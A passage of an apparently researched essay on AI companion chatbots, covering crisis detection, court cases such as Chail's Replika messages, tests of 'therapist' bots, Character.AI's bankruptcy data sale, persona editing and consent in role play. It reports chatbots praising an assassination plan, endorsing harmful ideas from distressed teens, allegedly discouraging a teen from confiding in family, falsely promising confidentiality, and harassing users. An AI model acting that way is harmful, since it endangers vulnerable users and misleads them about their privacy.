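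A chatbot has to recognize Marek's suicide plan before it can respond to it. He may never use the word "suicide" and may instead write a story in which his character walks out into the snow. A chatbot that goes along with stories by default will just continue the story. Sycophancy makes this worse, because the model may also endorse the plan.

Companies can add a detector that looks for signs of danger, but rarity makes its job hard. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a group of 10,000 users that is 15 people. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will then flag

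15 × 0.90 + 9,985 × 0.01 = 13.5 + 99.85 ≈ 113 people,

of whom about 12% are in danger. (The error rates are invented for the example.) If the chatbot responds to every flag by refusing to continue and giving a helpline number, most of the people it cuts off will have wanted only to talk about a bad week. They have met exactly the reaction that kept them from telling a friend. A stricter threshold spares more of them and misses more people like Marek.

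The dilemma is milder if the first response to a flag is a question such as "Are you thinking about ending your life?" Asking does little harm to someone who isn't, and someone who is may answer. Several laws now require some kind of crisis procedure, but a procedure can comply with the law and still lead to a poor conversation.

### Chail and two deaths

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he had gone with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika chatbot he called Sarai. Prosecutors read some of them to the court. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and when he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise".

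Chail pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a psychiatric hospital, and a further five on extended licence. The judge found that Chail had homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic, and that he was psychotic by the time he went to Windsor. The court didn't have to decide whether he would have gone without the chatbot's messages, and Replika's maker was not on trial. The messages, which are part of the court record, show a lonely and very ill young man whose chatbot responded as warmly to his plan as to his feelings.

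The evidence in two American suicide cases is different because it comes mainly from lawsuits. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with a character on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that year. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises her allegations that the company's chatbots drew him into an exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. In published excerpts, the character objected when he wrote openly about suicide, but when he later wrote of coming home to her, she urged him to do so.

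In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the mother's claims to proceed. The judge assumed the allegations were true, as is standard at that stage, and made no findings of fact. Character.AI settled several such suits in 2026, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, so no jury weighed the evidence. In 2025 the company had barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. According to Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, it called these "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), a complaint filed that January, Kentucky's attorney general alleges that children can still easily reach the open-ended chats.

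In the second case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt. In one message quoted in their complaint, the chatbot tells him that his brother knows only the side he has chosen to show, while it has seen his darkest thoughts and is still there. OpenAI denies causing his death and responded in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the terms of use.

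Both accounts could be accurate. A chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and, between recommendations, present itself as the only one who understands. If the parents' quotation is representative, the chatbot's nonjudgment became an argument against telling anyone else, which a good therapist would take care to avoid.

### Tests of "therapist" characters

Character.AI has hosted characters that present themselves as therapists, psychologists and doctors. A lawsuit examines the causes of a tragedy after it has happened, but researchers can give many chatbots the same problem and count the bad answers.

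The psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as troubled teenagers in conversations with ten therapy and companion chatbots for *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025). The teenagers proposed harmful ideas, and the chatbots endorsed them in 19 of 60 cases. Four of the ten chatbots endorsed at least half of the ideas they were given, and none opposed all of them. All ten opposed a boy's wish to try cocaine, but nine supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month.

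*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots with prompts that involved suicidal thoughts, delusions and other symptoms. In one prompt, a person says they have just lost their job, then asks a factual question whose answer could help someone end their life. Some of the chatbots sympathised about the job and answered the question. Overall, the commercial therapy chatbots responded appropriately about half the time, compared with 93% for licensed therapists who saw the same prompts.

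Companies have since updated many of these models, so today's failure rates are probably different, and neither test measures what a real teenager would do after a bad answer. The tests do show that calling a character a therapist gave it a therapist's manner without the habit of asking why someone wants to know.

### Four ways a chatbot takes part in harm

Chatbots can do harm in ways other than going along with a user's plan. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed 35,390 excerpts of conversations with Replika that 10,149 users had posted on Reddit. They sorted the harmful conduct into six kinds, including harassment, verbal abuse and privacy violations. They also identified four roles that the chatbot played, which differ in who starts the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot takes part.

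| Role | Who starts it | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | The chatbot | Does the harm itself, for example by harassing or insulting the user |
| Instigator | The chatbot | Brings up a harmful act and leaves it to the user |
| Facilitator | The user | Actively helps or joins in |
| Enabler | The user | Approves or encourages without joining in |

Under this scheme, Sarai was an enabler because Chail brought the plan and the chatbot praised it. A chatbot that answers a suicidal person's factual question is a facilitator. In both roles, the chatbot accepts something a careful listener would challenge. A company can work on this by training the model to distinguish feelings from plans.

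Such training wouldn't help with a chatbot that acts as a perpetrator. Some users went to Replika for acceptance and got insults or unwanted sexual messages, so users can't even count on not being blamed. But people tend to post conversations that are funny, touching or shocking, so the excerpts can't show how common any of this is in private.

### A listener that keeps records

Marek's chatbot won't tell his mother about the wine, but the company probably has a copy of the conversation. Vecchione and colleagues say the privacy that users feel is illusory. In the United States, HIPAA, the health privacy law that binds clinics, doesn't cover these chats. A court can order a company to hand them over, and the terms of service may let the company share them or train new models on them.

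Users vary in how much they know about this, and the best informed are not always the most worried. One interviewee observed that anyone who logged into his accounts could read all his deepest fears. Others used temporary chats or chose a company whose privacy terms they preferred, though they could only pick from the available settings.

A chatbot can also give false assurances. Two American consumer groups tested a "therapist" on Character.AI and received the assurance, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones (2026) quotes the exchange from a court filing by the states in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. The model had produced what a therapist would be likely to say, but it had no control over the company's servers, which could have a new owner within a year of the states' filing.

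Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell all or nearly all of its assets, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Two days later, 40 attorneys general warned the court about the private conversations the company held. They set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. The company's standard contract for bidders included none of them, as Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of an independent privacy expert to advise it on any sale, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

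The first bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million in cash. The company had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it on 14 November. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the proposed agreement neither required the company to keep the existing privacy protections nor restricted what it could do with the data. Character.AI asked to keep the bidder's backer secret. Harrison Dupré reports that the judge made disclosure a condition of the bid and that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

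Forty-two attorneys general objected to a plan to auction off Character.AI users' private chats. The data covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The chats included sexual conversations and talk of self-harm, eating disorders and suicide, some of it with "therapist" and "physician" characters. Each chat was linked to a profile and an internet address. Although the characters did not judge users, Character.AI had given risk scores to those it had flagged.

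The states pointed out that the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. They argued that bankruptcy doesn't release a company from such promises or from the laws that protect children's data. They asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. They added that the terms proposed at the time would let a buyer ignore requests to delete data and pass the data on to a new owner without telling anyone.

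Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately won a $20 million licence to some of the company's technology, which excludes the app and users' chat histories. Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will move to the new owner, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

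Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands, at least in part. The states had objected to the sale of any chats that users created while they were minors, and someone who confided in a character at 16 may now be 19 and have an adult account. The company may also have some children listed as adults. The transfer appears to include sensitive conversations that adults had with "therapists".

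The company disputes that the deal is a sale of data to a data buyer. It says it is transferring the histories so that people can keep using their accounts without interruption, and that the new owner is committed to the same privacy standards. The transfer benefits some users, because a companion without its history may no longer seem like the same companion. But a user who wants to erase a confession needs the buyer to delete it, and the first proposed contract gave users no right to demand that.

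As of 5 December 2026, the sale still needs approval from the bankruptcy judge, Brendan Shannon, who is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

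## Choosing, editing and resetting a chatbot partner

Marek may not be able to make the company erase his confession, but he can often delete it from the chatbot's memory, which he couldn't do with a friend. If he deletes the stored note about the wine and opens a new chat, the character will probably greet him the next morning as though the evening had never happened.

### Four powers over a partner

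Apps give users four main ways to customise a chatbot, and each changes a different part of what goes into a reply.

| Power | What it changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a persona | The instructions at the start of the text | Replika, Character.AI, Kindroid, Nomi |
| Giving feedback | The kinds of reply the app favours | Replika, Digi |
| Regenerating or editing a reply | The conversation so far | Character.AI, SillyTavern, Xoul AI |
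| Resetting memory | The stored notes about the user and the story | Replika, ChatGPT, Character.AI |

Replika users choose their chatbot's skin tone, clothes, hobbies and personality traits, according to *Replika*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The traits cost coins or gems, the app's currencies. Replika's *How do Traits and Interests work* gives the example of "Sassy", which makes the chatbot's tone sassier. Kindroid users can set a personality, a backstory and key memories, and Nomi users can also customise backstories.

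Feedback shapes the partner more gradually. Replika lets users upvote or downvote any message, or mark it as funny, offensive or meaningless. McStay (2022) describes in *Replika in the Metaverse* how the app predicted which messages the user was most likely to upvote before it sent one, so votes could also affect which messages a user never saw. The company has since rebuilt the app, so the current version may work differently.

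Digi's *Downvoting*, a help page for another companion app, advises users to keep regenerating and downvoting unsuitable replies. It compares votes to the facial expressions and gestures people use to guide one another in conversation, and it assures users that downvoting doesn't harm Digi or take away its freedom. The comparison is only partly right, because a friend who sees you frown at her joke may drop the subject, but she may also decide you are being too serious and tell another joke.

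Regenerating means asking the model for a different reply to the same message. Character.AI and SillyTavern, a program for chatting with a language model through a connection the user sets up, both call this a swipe. SillyTavern's *Chatting* also explains how to edit or delete any message, hide one from the model, and save a checkpoint in the story. Character.AI also has an edit button for characters' replies, according to TechIssuesToday. Xoul AI's *Chat Interface* describes a rewind command that deletes every reply after a chosen message, and a branch command that starts a second version of the chat and keeps the first.

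Memory can be harder to reset than it looks. Replika lets users add and delete the facts shown in a Memory tab, but a deeper layer draws on patterns in the whole conversation history. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact from ChatGPT to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, and then to remove it from anywhere else it appears, such as archived chats and connected apps. So Marek might delete the note about the wine and still get a reply that alludes to the wine. Blockchain News reports that Character.AI's newer tools let users pin messages and edit a list of facts about the characters.

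### How a refusal disappears

Suppose a user invites Edda, the lighthouse keeper, to a dance. She replies, "No. The lamp needs tending, and I don't dance." He wants her to come, so he presses the regenerate button.

1. The app sets the refusal aside and gives the model the same text as before: the persona, the stored memories and the conversation up to the invitation.
2. The model draws a new reply. Nothing in the text indicates that Edda has already said no.
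3. If she declines again, the user presses the button again.
4. Eventually she replies, "Aye. One dance." The user answers, and her acceptance becomes part of the conversation that the model reads from then on.

If each draw has a probability p of producing an acceptance, the chance of at least one acceptance in k draws is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose, for illustration, that Edda is reluctant and accepts only 10% of the time. Each draw is generated without any record of the earlier refusals, so the probability of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, in ten draws and about 90% in 22. A woman who had turned a man down nine times would be less likely to accept the tenth invitation, and by then she might have stopped speaking to him.

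If the user is in a hurry, he can edit the reply and write Edda's acceptance himself.

Removing the refusal also changes what happens afterwards. If the user had kept it, he might have asked why she wouldn't leave the lamp. Edda might have told him about a night when it went out, he might have found someone to mind it, and she might have spent the dance glancing at the window. In the regenerated version, nothing prompts the model to produce any of this, because the text contains no refusal to explain or overcome. The text now shows Edda agreeing to go to a dance when asked, so she will probably accept the next invitation more readily too.

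Cloudscape's *Response regeneration*, a software design guide, compares regenerating a reply to travelling back in time. In the system it describes, regenerating an earlier reply deletes every message after it so that the new version doesn't conflict with the old one. A user of such a system who regenerates a refusal from last Tuesday also loses all the messages that followed it.

In March 2026, Character.AI announced limits on how often free users can swipe for a different reply, PiunikaWeb (2026) reports. They can continue past the limit by spending an in-app currency called Charms, while subscribers have no limit. The company said it needed to manage the cost of running the service, and many users complained that swiping was too central to role play to restrict. The exact limit was unclear, but a free user whose character keeps giving unwanted replies may now have to accept one or pay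 for another.

People regenerate replies for many reasons besides overturning a refusal, such as fixing wrong names, removing plot holes and getting rid of unwanted sexual or violent turns. Regenerating can add friction to a romance as well as remove it. One Reddit user quoted by Kieserman and colleagues wanted a chatbot to fall in love with them gradually, but it proposed marriage after they gave it a single compliment. Regenerating the proposal would make that romance slower and more like one with a person.

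### Quarrels that a user can undo

If Edda's refusal had turned into a quarrel, the user could have erased that as well. Knox and colleagues call the feature that allows this "user-editable state". They discuss one form in particular, the checkpoint rollback, which returns a companion to an earlier state and erases its memories and personality changes since then.

They hypothesise that people who can roll back a conflict may make a habit of it and never learn to repair one. Suppose the user tells Edda that nobody would miss her if the sea took her. If he said this to a person, he would have to notice that he had hurt her, apologise without making excuses, and put up with a week of coldness, not knowing whether she would forgive him. With Edda, he can roll the conversation back to before the remark and do none of this.

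Knox and colleagues also suggest that some users may become anxious perfectionists who reset a companion whenever they notice a flaw. They illustrate this with a story by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. They test neither suggestion, and they think it is hard to predict whether editing a partner would harm users.

Replaying a scene could teach someone to handle conflict. A Reddit user in the study by Kieserman and colleagues role-played situations that had previously triggered mental health episodes. The user felt that nobody could get hurt in the chats and credited them with helping to develop better strategies. SillyTavern suggests that users who wish they had said something different edit their own message and then regenerate the reply. A user who replaces a clumsy apology with a kinder one is practising repair, unlike one who keeps his own words and regenerates Edda's reply until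 she isn't offended.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving one group of users an app with editing and rollback and another group the same app without them, then comparing how the two groups handled disagreements with friends a few months later. The hypothesis is plausible but has no direct support yet.

### Powerful characters on Character.AI

The study by Kieserman and colleagues is the best guide to the partners people design when they can design anyone. The researchers analysed 2,468 character descriptions collected between April and August 2025, 1,468 of them for the most popular characters and 1,000 for characters chosen at random. They sorted the relationships by hand and used an AI model to extract simple facts such as gender and age.

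| What the description contains | Popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user, or the suggestion of one | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Obsessive or possessive attachment | 18% | 9% |
| A school setting | 20% | 14% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |
| A character from existing fiction | 39% | 57% |

The "intimate" label covers husbands and secret crushes, but also characters whose creators describe them only as charming or flirty. Among popular descriptions that mention gender, 87% include at least one male character and 17% include at least one female character.

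When the power is unequal, the user usually has less of it. For example, the character is a chief executive and the user is his assistant, or the character runs a mafia family to which the user owes money. Characters in unequal relationships make up 26% of all popular characters, including those that aren't intimate. Even if all of them were intimate, they would be only about 41% of the intimate characters (26 divided by 63), so the user is often in the weaker position in these romances, but not in most of them.

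Unequal power, violence and possessiveness are more common among the popular characters than in the random sample. Users may be looking for these features, but a character can also become popular because the platform displays it prominently.

The descriptions don't show how the chats went. A user can start a chat with a character described as a feared mafia boss and then have him do housework. The popularity figures don't help much, because they combine messages from all users and can't distinguish a few devoted users from many curious ones. The sample is also limited to English, and the site map the researchers started from left out some popular characters based on real people, whose personas raise a separate problem of consent.

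In *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, an article from the researchers' university, NYU Tandon, Kieserman says the characters seem closer to fan fiction than to a replacement for companionship. The unequal power fits this reading, because it has long been a staple of romance novels. A reader can enjoy a book about a ruthless duke without wanting to marry one, and she can stop reading whenever she likes.

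A chatbot user has far more control over the story than a reader does. She may play a mafia boss's captive, but she can regenerate anything he says, rewrite his personality or delete him. The description covers only her power as a character, so it doesn't show that she wants a partner who really has power over her.

### A girlfriend with a mind of her own

Replika users have wanted a similar combination of control and independence. For *Ideal technologies, ideal women*, Depounti, Saukko and Natale (2022) studied a Reddit forum of about 30,000 members, mostly men, who discussed using the app as a girlfriend. They analysed 110 of the most popular posts from January to May 2021, which averaged 25 comments each.

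The men talked about "training" their girlfriends, but they also wanted them to have minds of their own. They were delighted when a Replika was sarcastic or used a word they hadn't taught it. They disliked the ready-made traits the app sold, such as "caring" or "shy", because they expected a personality to develop through training. But they complained when the chatbot showed its independence by being rude or playing hard to get, which some likened to rejection by real women.

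Depounti and colleagues conclude that these users repeated old ideas about male control of women and technology while believing they were creating something new. The users' ideal girlfriend was sexually confident but nurturing, and she liked video games. Her avatar was usually young, thin and white.

These ideals come only partly from users. McStay points out that Microsoft wrote XiaoIce's persona in China as an 18-year-old girl who is extremely knowledgeable but "never comes across as egotistical". Kieserman and colleagues cite an earlier exploration of Character.AI, which found that masculine characters were commonly dominant, cold and possessive, while feminine ones were caring or comforting. A model trained on romance fiction will probably fill in the rest of the stereotype even when the persona text only hints at it.

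The study drew on the most popular posts on one forum in 2021, which can't represent all Replika users, and it doesn't show that anyone came to think differently about women. The men also wanted more than obedience. Most said they had no girlfriend, and many described themselves as depressed, isolated and in need of tenderness. Depounti and Saukko (2025), in *‘You Cannot Expect Such Validation in Real Life’*, found that women who had romances with Replika also imagined an attentive partner, so the wish for one isn't limited to men. These women also used the chatbot to manage their emotions.

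Regenerating replies can partly satisfy both wishes, even though they seem contradictory. The model draws its replies at random, so a character can surprise the user, who keeps the surprises he likes and discards the others. After a few months he may have a partner who seems to have a mind of her own but has hardly ever opposed him.

### What a made-to-order partner is good for

Writers need this kind of control because they rewrite characters all the time, and it would be absurd to insist that they keep a character's first answer. Reddit users described using Character.AI to get past writer's block and to finally develop ideas for fan fiction they had never finished. Another user asked whether anyone else got so worried about a television character that they put the character through therapy.

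Customisation also lets people explore an identity before telling anyone they know. Among the popular Character.AI descriptions that state a sexuality, 36% include a gay character, 28% a bisexual one and 24% a straight one. Creators are probably more likely to mention sexuality when a character isn't straight, and many readers of gay romance aren't gay. But for someone who can't safely date where they live, a private romance with a gay or bisexual character may be the first chance to find out what they want.

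The case is perhaps strongest for people whom dating excludes. McStay reports that Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, has defended romantic relationships with the chatbot by pointing to disabled users who need a connection and to people who believe they will never have a romance again. Kuyda had a product to sell, but users make the same point. One wrote on Reddit that role play provided experiences they had never had, such as being loved or taken care of by a partner. If that user's realistic alternative is no partner at all, comparing the chatbot with a happy marriage would be unfair.

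A common objection is that a partner made to fit someone's existing tastes will rarely surprise or change them. A woman who thinks she hates hills won't choose a boyfriend who encourages her to climb one, so she never discovers that she likes the view. People also choose human partners by taste, but those partners have many qualities that nobody chose.

Chatbots can be more surprising than the objection implies. One writer in the study by Kieserman and colleagues enjoyed Character.AI because the story no longer consisted only of their own ideas. Replika users liked it when the chatbot recommended music or films. Users can also ask a chatbot to push back, and one was trying to teach a chatbot that relationships "aren't always just happy and lovey".

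Personal change often requires someone else to persist. A wife who dislikes her husband's gambling can bring it up for years, and he can't remove the subject from her memory. A user who sets up a chatbot to be argumentative can stop the arguments as soon as they become uncomfortable, which is often when they might have helped. This matters more to someone who spends ten years with the same companion than to a novelist or someone trying out a new identity for a month. But this argument is based on reasoning about how people change, and none of these studies followed users long enough to test it.

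### When someone else edits the partner

In *Grooming an ideal chatbot by training the algorithm*, Pan, Fortunati and Edwards found that members of an early online community of Replika users put considerable thought and feeling into training their chatbots. Depounti and colleagues call this creative role largely illusory, because users have little or no access to the system beneath the interface.

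Updates show the limits of users' control. By 2021, Replika users were calling the dull, repetitive behaviour that followed an update "Post-Update Blues". Replika acknowledges that an update can make a companion seem different, and advises users to keep chatting and reacting to its messages until it feels like itself again, which in effect means repeating part of the training. The company can also remove features that users regard as part of the relationship, as it did with erotic role play in 2023.

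In 2026 Character.AI removed several models that users liked and replaced them with a set called PipSqueak 2. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes hundreds of angry Reddit posts and an official feedback thread with 1,000 comments, almost all negative. One user complained that the new model tended to narrate action without taking much part in the dialogue.

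A character can change even if nobody edits its description. If a new model generates Edda's replies from the same description, she may become talkative or lose the dry humour that made her user fond of her. He can edit her replies one at a time, but he can't bring back the old model.

On Character.AI, the person who wrote a character can also change it. Kieserman and colleagues found that some creators temporarily took misbehaving characters offline to rework them. Someone who has grown attached to a stranger's character may therefore return to find it rewritten.

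## Role play with a partner that cannot refuse

Sometimes an update makes a chatbot refuse what it used to accept. When Replika removed erotic role play in 2023, a user who thought of his chatbot Lily Rose as his wife called her "a shell of her former self" (UnHerd, 2023). He was overjoyed when the company restored the feature. The company, not the chatbot, decided when Lily Rose would refuse him and when she would accept him again.

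### What consent requires

Consent requires someone who can agree, refuse and withdraw. Eskens (2017), in *Is Sex With Robots Rape?*, lists the conditions that most philosophers writing on the subject accept. The person must know the relevant facts, choose without coercion, and be able to weigh the act's risks and benefits. They must also express their consent, in words or otherwise, so that others can recognise it.

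Danaher (2017), in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, draws on a legal distinction between being willing and signalling willingness. People can judge a partner's willingness only from the signals, which is why they argue so much about which signals should count. When Edda, the lighthouse keeper, says "Aye. One dance", there is a signal but no willingness behind it. Her answer is simulated consent, meaning a character's words of agreement or refusal when no one has agreed or refused. Eskens points out that programming Edda to say yes more clearly, or no more often, would not make her answer an act of consent or refusal.

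A user may therefore encounter a refusal from the character or from the company's filter, and both differ from a person's refusal.

| Who or what refuses | Why the answer is no | What changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A person | She doesn't want to, and she need not explain | She changes her mind |
| A character | The persona and the story so far make a refusal a likely next line | The user regenerates the reply, edits it or moves the story on |
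| A filter | The company forbids the subject | The company changes its policy |

A filter's refusal can protect a child using the app, or the company's reputation, but it doesn't protect the character. Lily Rose's refusals came from a filter but reached users in her voice, which may be part of why they hurt. A stock message from the company would have disappointed the man in Denver without making him feel that his wife had changed.

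The user can consent to a scene with a chatbot, and can stop if they dislike where it is going. A chatbot that keeps sending sexual messages to an unwilling user is harassing a real person.

### Negotiation, safewords and aftercare

Consent friction is easiest to see where people have made rules for it. Some practitioners of BDSM (bondage and discipline, dominance and submission, and sadism and masochism) act out scenes of force that everyone involved has agreed to, which is called consensual non-consent.

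Suppose Ana and Leo want to play a scene in which he captures her and she protests. They first talk about what each wants, what is out of bounds, and what might bring back bad memories. Because Ana will be saying "no" as part of the scene, they choose "harbour" as the word that really means no. If either of them says it, the scene stops at once. Afterwards they look after each other, which practitioners call aftercare, and talk about how it went.

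These conversations can change the fantasy. Leo may discover that he hates being cast as an attacker, and Ana may find that she was more interested in being chased than in being caught. They may agree on a scene that neither would have written alone, or decide not to play one. During the scene, Leo has to keep watching Ana because she might freeze and be unable to say the safe word.

In *Contextual negation by moral opposition*, Mulert (2026) uses research on BDSM to explain why a scene like this differs from abuse. Consent is a continuing process, and a partner who ignores a safeword has committed a sexual assault. One study she cites found that practitioners were less likely than students or online workers to accept myths about rape or to blame victims. The culture of negotiation may have taught them to reject these beliefs, but people who already rejected them may also be more likely to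 join.

The practice often falls short of the ideal. Two people can agree to "slapping" and find out too late that one meant a light tap on the face and the other meant hard blows to the body. Abusers can use BDSM as a cover, and the stigma makes it harder for victims to go to the police. In a survey of 1,440 American students, 10% had tried consensual non-consent, and those who had were more likely to have recently suffered violence from a partner. The researchers suggest that some may find it an empowering way to cope, while others may have been pressured into it. Mulert limits her defence to scenes where the partners follow the rules and meet as equals.

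### Kink with a chatbot

Someone who role-plays with a chatbot can't injure a partner and doesn't have to tell anyone about an embarrassing wish. Mulert reports that the founder of Cybrothel, a Berlin business that offers AI-enabled sex robots, says customers like that the machine "doesn't judge". Anyone afraid of a spouse's reaction could like a text chat for the same reason. A person curious about submission can also try it for an hour and see whether it still appeals, without having to trust a stranger.

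Some users also borrow the vocabulary of BDSM. The Substack writer chorrocks, in *Virtual Intelligence and the Perfect Mate*, objects to a project in which a sexologist publishes essays under the name of Seven, her submissive chatbot persona. Defenders of such relationships speak of negotiated power exchange, safewords and aftercare. chorrocks replies that negotiation needs two parties with separate interests, a safeword needs someone able to judge that a scene has gone too far, and aftercare needs someone who has been through something. The dominant partner wrote Seven's personality, and therefore both his consent and any refusal.

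Clothes are a good example, because a human boyfriend might have said he hated the ones his partner chose. Seven wears a metal slave collar in all eight outfits on his character sheet. The persona "recognises" himself in some of the outfits and rejects others, but his operator chose them all and prompted the images. He also "discovered" a favourite colour palette that she had been using in his pictures for months.

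chorrocks accepts that private erotic fiction needs no consent from its characters. The objection is to presenting the character to an audience as someone who chooses and consents, especially with a professional's authority. This seems right as far as it goes. A reader who takes Seven's agreement as a model of negotiation would learn that a partner's limits are whatever one has written for him.

But the criticism concerns users who play the dominant partner. If the user plays the submissive one, a safeword protects a real person. She can also close the app, which is a more reliable exit than Ana has. But she loses the attention that a partner like Leo would give her. A chatbot that reads only her typed messages can't see her shaking, and if she keeps typing the expected lines, it will probably continue the scene because it is cooperative by default.

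### Whether the user wrongs the chatbot

One argument against sexual role play with a chatbot treats the chatbot as the victim:

1. Sex is permissible only if every party to it gives valid consent.
2. A chatbot cannot give valid consent.
3. Sexual role play with a chatbot is therefore impermissible, and it wrongs the chatbot.

The second premise is hard to dispute for current chatbots, so the argument depends on whether the first applies to them. Eskens considers the same problem for robots. Sex with an animal or an unconscious person is wrong because neither can consent. A robot can't consent either, yet many people think sex with a robot doesn't violate anyone's consent. Eskens looks for a difference between the cases that would justify this view.

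Being artificial can't explain why a robot's consent wouldn't matter, because then a person with artificial body parts would have less of a claim to be asked. The absence of harm to the robot isn't enough either, since abusing an unconscious person is seriously wrong even if the victim never finds out and suffers no effects. Differences in understanding below the threshold for consent don't affect whether an act is permissible, so it doesn't matter that a robot understands less than a person with a severe cognitive disability. Two people below that threshold have equal protection, even if one understands much more than the other.

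Eskens argues that nobody needs a robot's consent because robots lack moral status. On several established accounts, a being matters for its own sake only if it is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences such as pleasure and pain, and robots have no such experiences. Mulert makes the point with the example of a sock, which can't consent to anything, though nobody would call its use non-consensual.

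On this view, a scene in an online game with other players could look the same on screen as one in a chat with Edda and still differ morally, because the other players are people whose consent matters. In *The Ethics of Virtual Sexual Assault*, Danaher finds good initial grounds for treating unwanted sexual acts in virtual worlds as serious wrongs, and examines the objections that they aren't real or are only part of a game.

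Eskens's conclusion holds only while robots lack sentience and self-awareness. If a chatbot had experiences or interests, its scripted agreement would make matters worse for the user. It would be like an animal, which has interests but cannot consent, and people would have to leave it alone. chorrocks makes this argument against people who say that their companions are conscious and have chosen them. If Seven is a person, he can't leave and his operator decides what he looks like and says, and if he isn't a person, he hasn't consented to anything.

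In *Robot sex and consent*, Frank and Nyholm (2017) ask whether it is conceivable, possible and desirable for robots to consent to sex, and they consider reasons for answering yes and no to each question. The answers depend partly on how consent relates to free will and consciousness. They suggest that if robots could consent, sex with them might set a good example for sex between people. Such a robot would also have to be free to refuse the customer who had paid for it, so few companies seem likely to sell one.

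The way chatbots produce replies gives another reason to doubt that current characters have a will that anyone could violate. If a user regenerates Edda's answer ten times and gets nine refusals and one acceptance, none of the ten reflects a decision she made. Her general tendency to refuse is also weak evidence of a will, because the user can reverse it by changing one sentence of the persona, and the model doesn't retain the old preference.

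AI companies disagree about how seriously to take the possibility that a model could be wronged. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. According to *Can AI 'feel' pain?* in Business Standard, the ban covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, research or dark themes in fiction. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, so the rule is a precaution. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot, he has also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", arguing that a model that learns in training that its welfare matters could become very hard to control.

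Suleyman's second point is about how training affects a model's behaviour, so it could be correct even if he were wrong about consciousness. Anthropic's rule exempts dark fiction, so it does little to settle the ethics of role play. A user who writes a villain's cruelty into a story is not tormenting the model for its own sake, though a long scene containing nothing but cruelty could be hard to classify.

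Many critics of AI intimacy don't claim that the chatbot is a victim. In *AI Companions and Consent*, a post for a campaign against sexual assault, Leis (2026) says that nobody can violate an AI's consent, but worries about what users will come to expect from people.

### What the product expresses

A flag or a racist joke can be offensive because of what it stands for, even if it injures nobody. Robert Sparrow's argument about sex robots works in this way. Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, accepts that a robot without experiences can't be a victim of rape. He is concerned with robots that look like women and can refuse sex:

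1. What an act represents depends on how a community would understand it, whatever the user privately has in mind.
2. People would understand a realistic female robot as representing a woman, and sex with it after it has refused as representing rape.
3. Designing a robot for this purpose expresses contempt for women, even if no customer ever uses it that way.
4. Designing it is therefore wrong, whether or not it leads to more assaults.

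Sparrow also believes that such robots would lead to more assaults, but he admits that researchers have argued for decades about whether violent or sexual media have such effects. The argument about expression is meant to hold whether or not the robots would lead to more assaults. It applies more strongly to the designer than to the user, because a team has to work on the product for a long time and someone has to pay for it.

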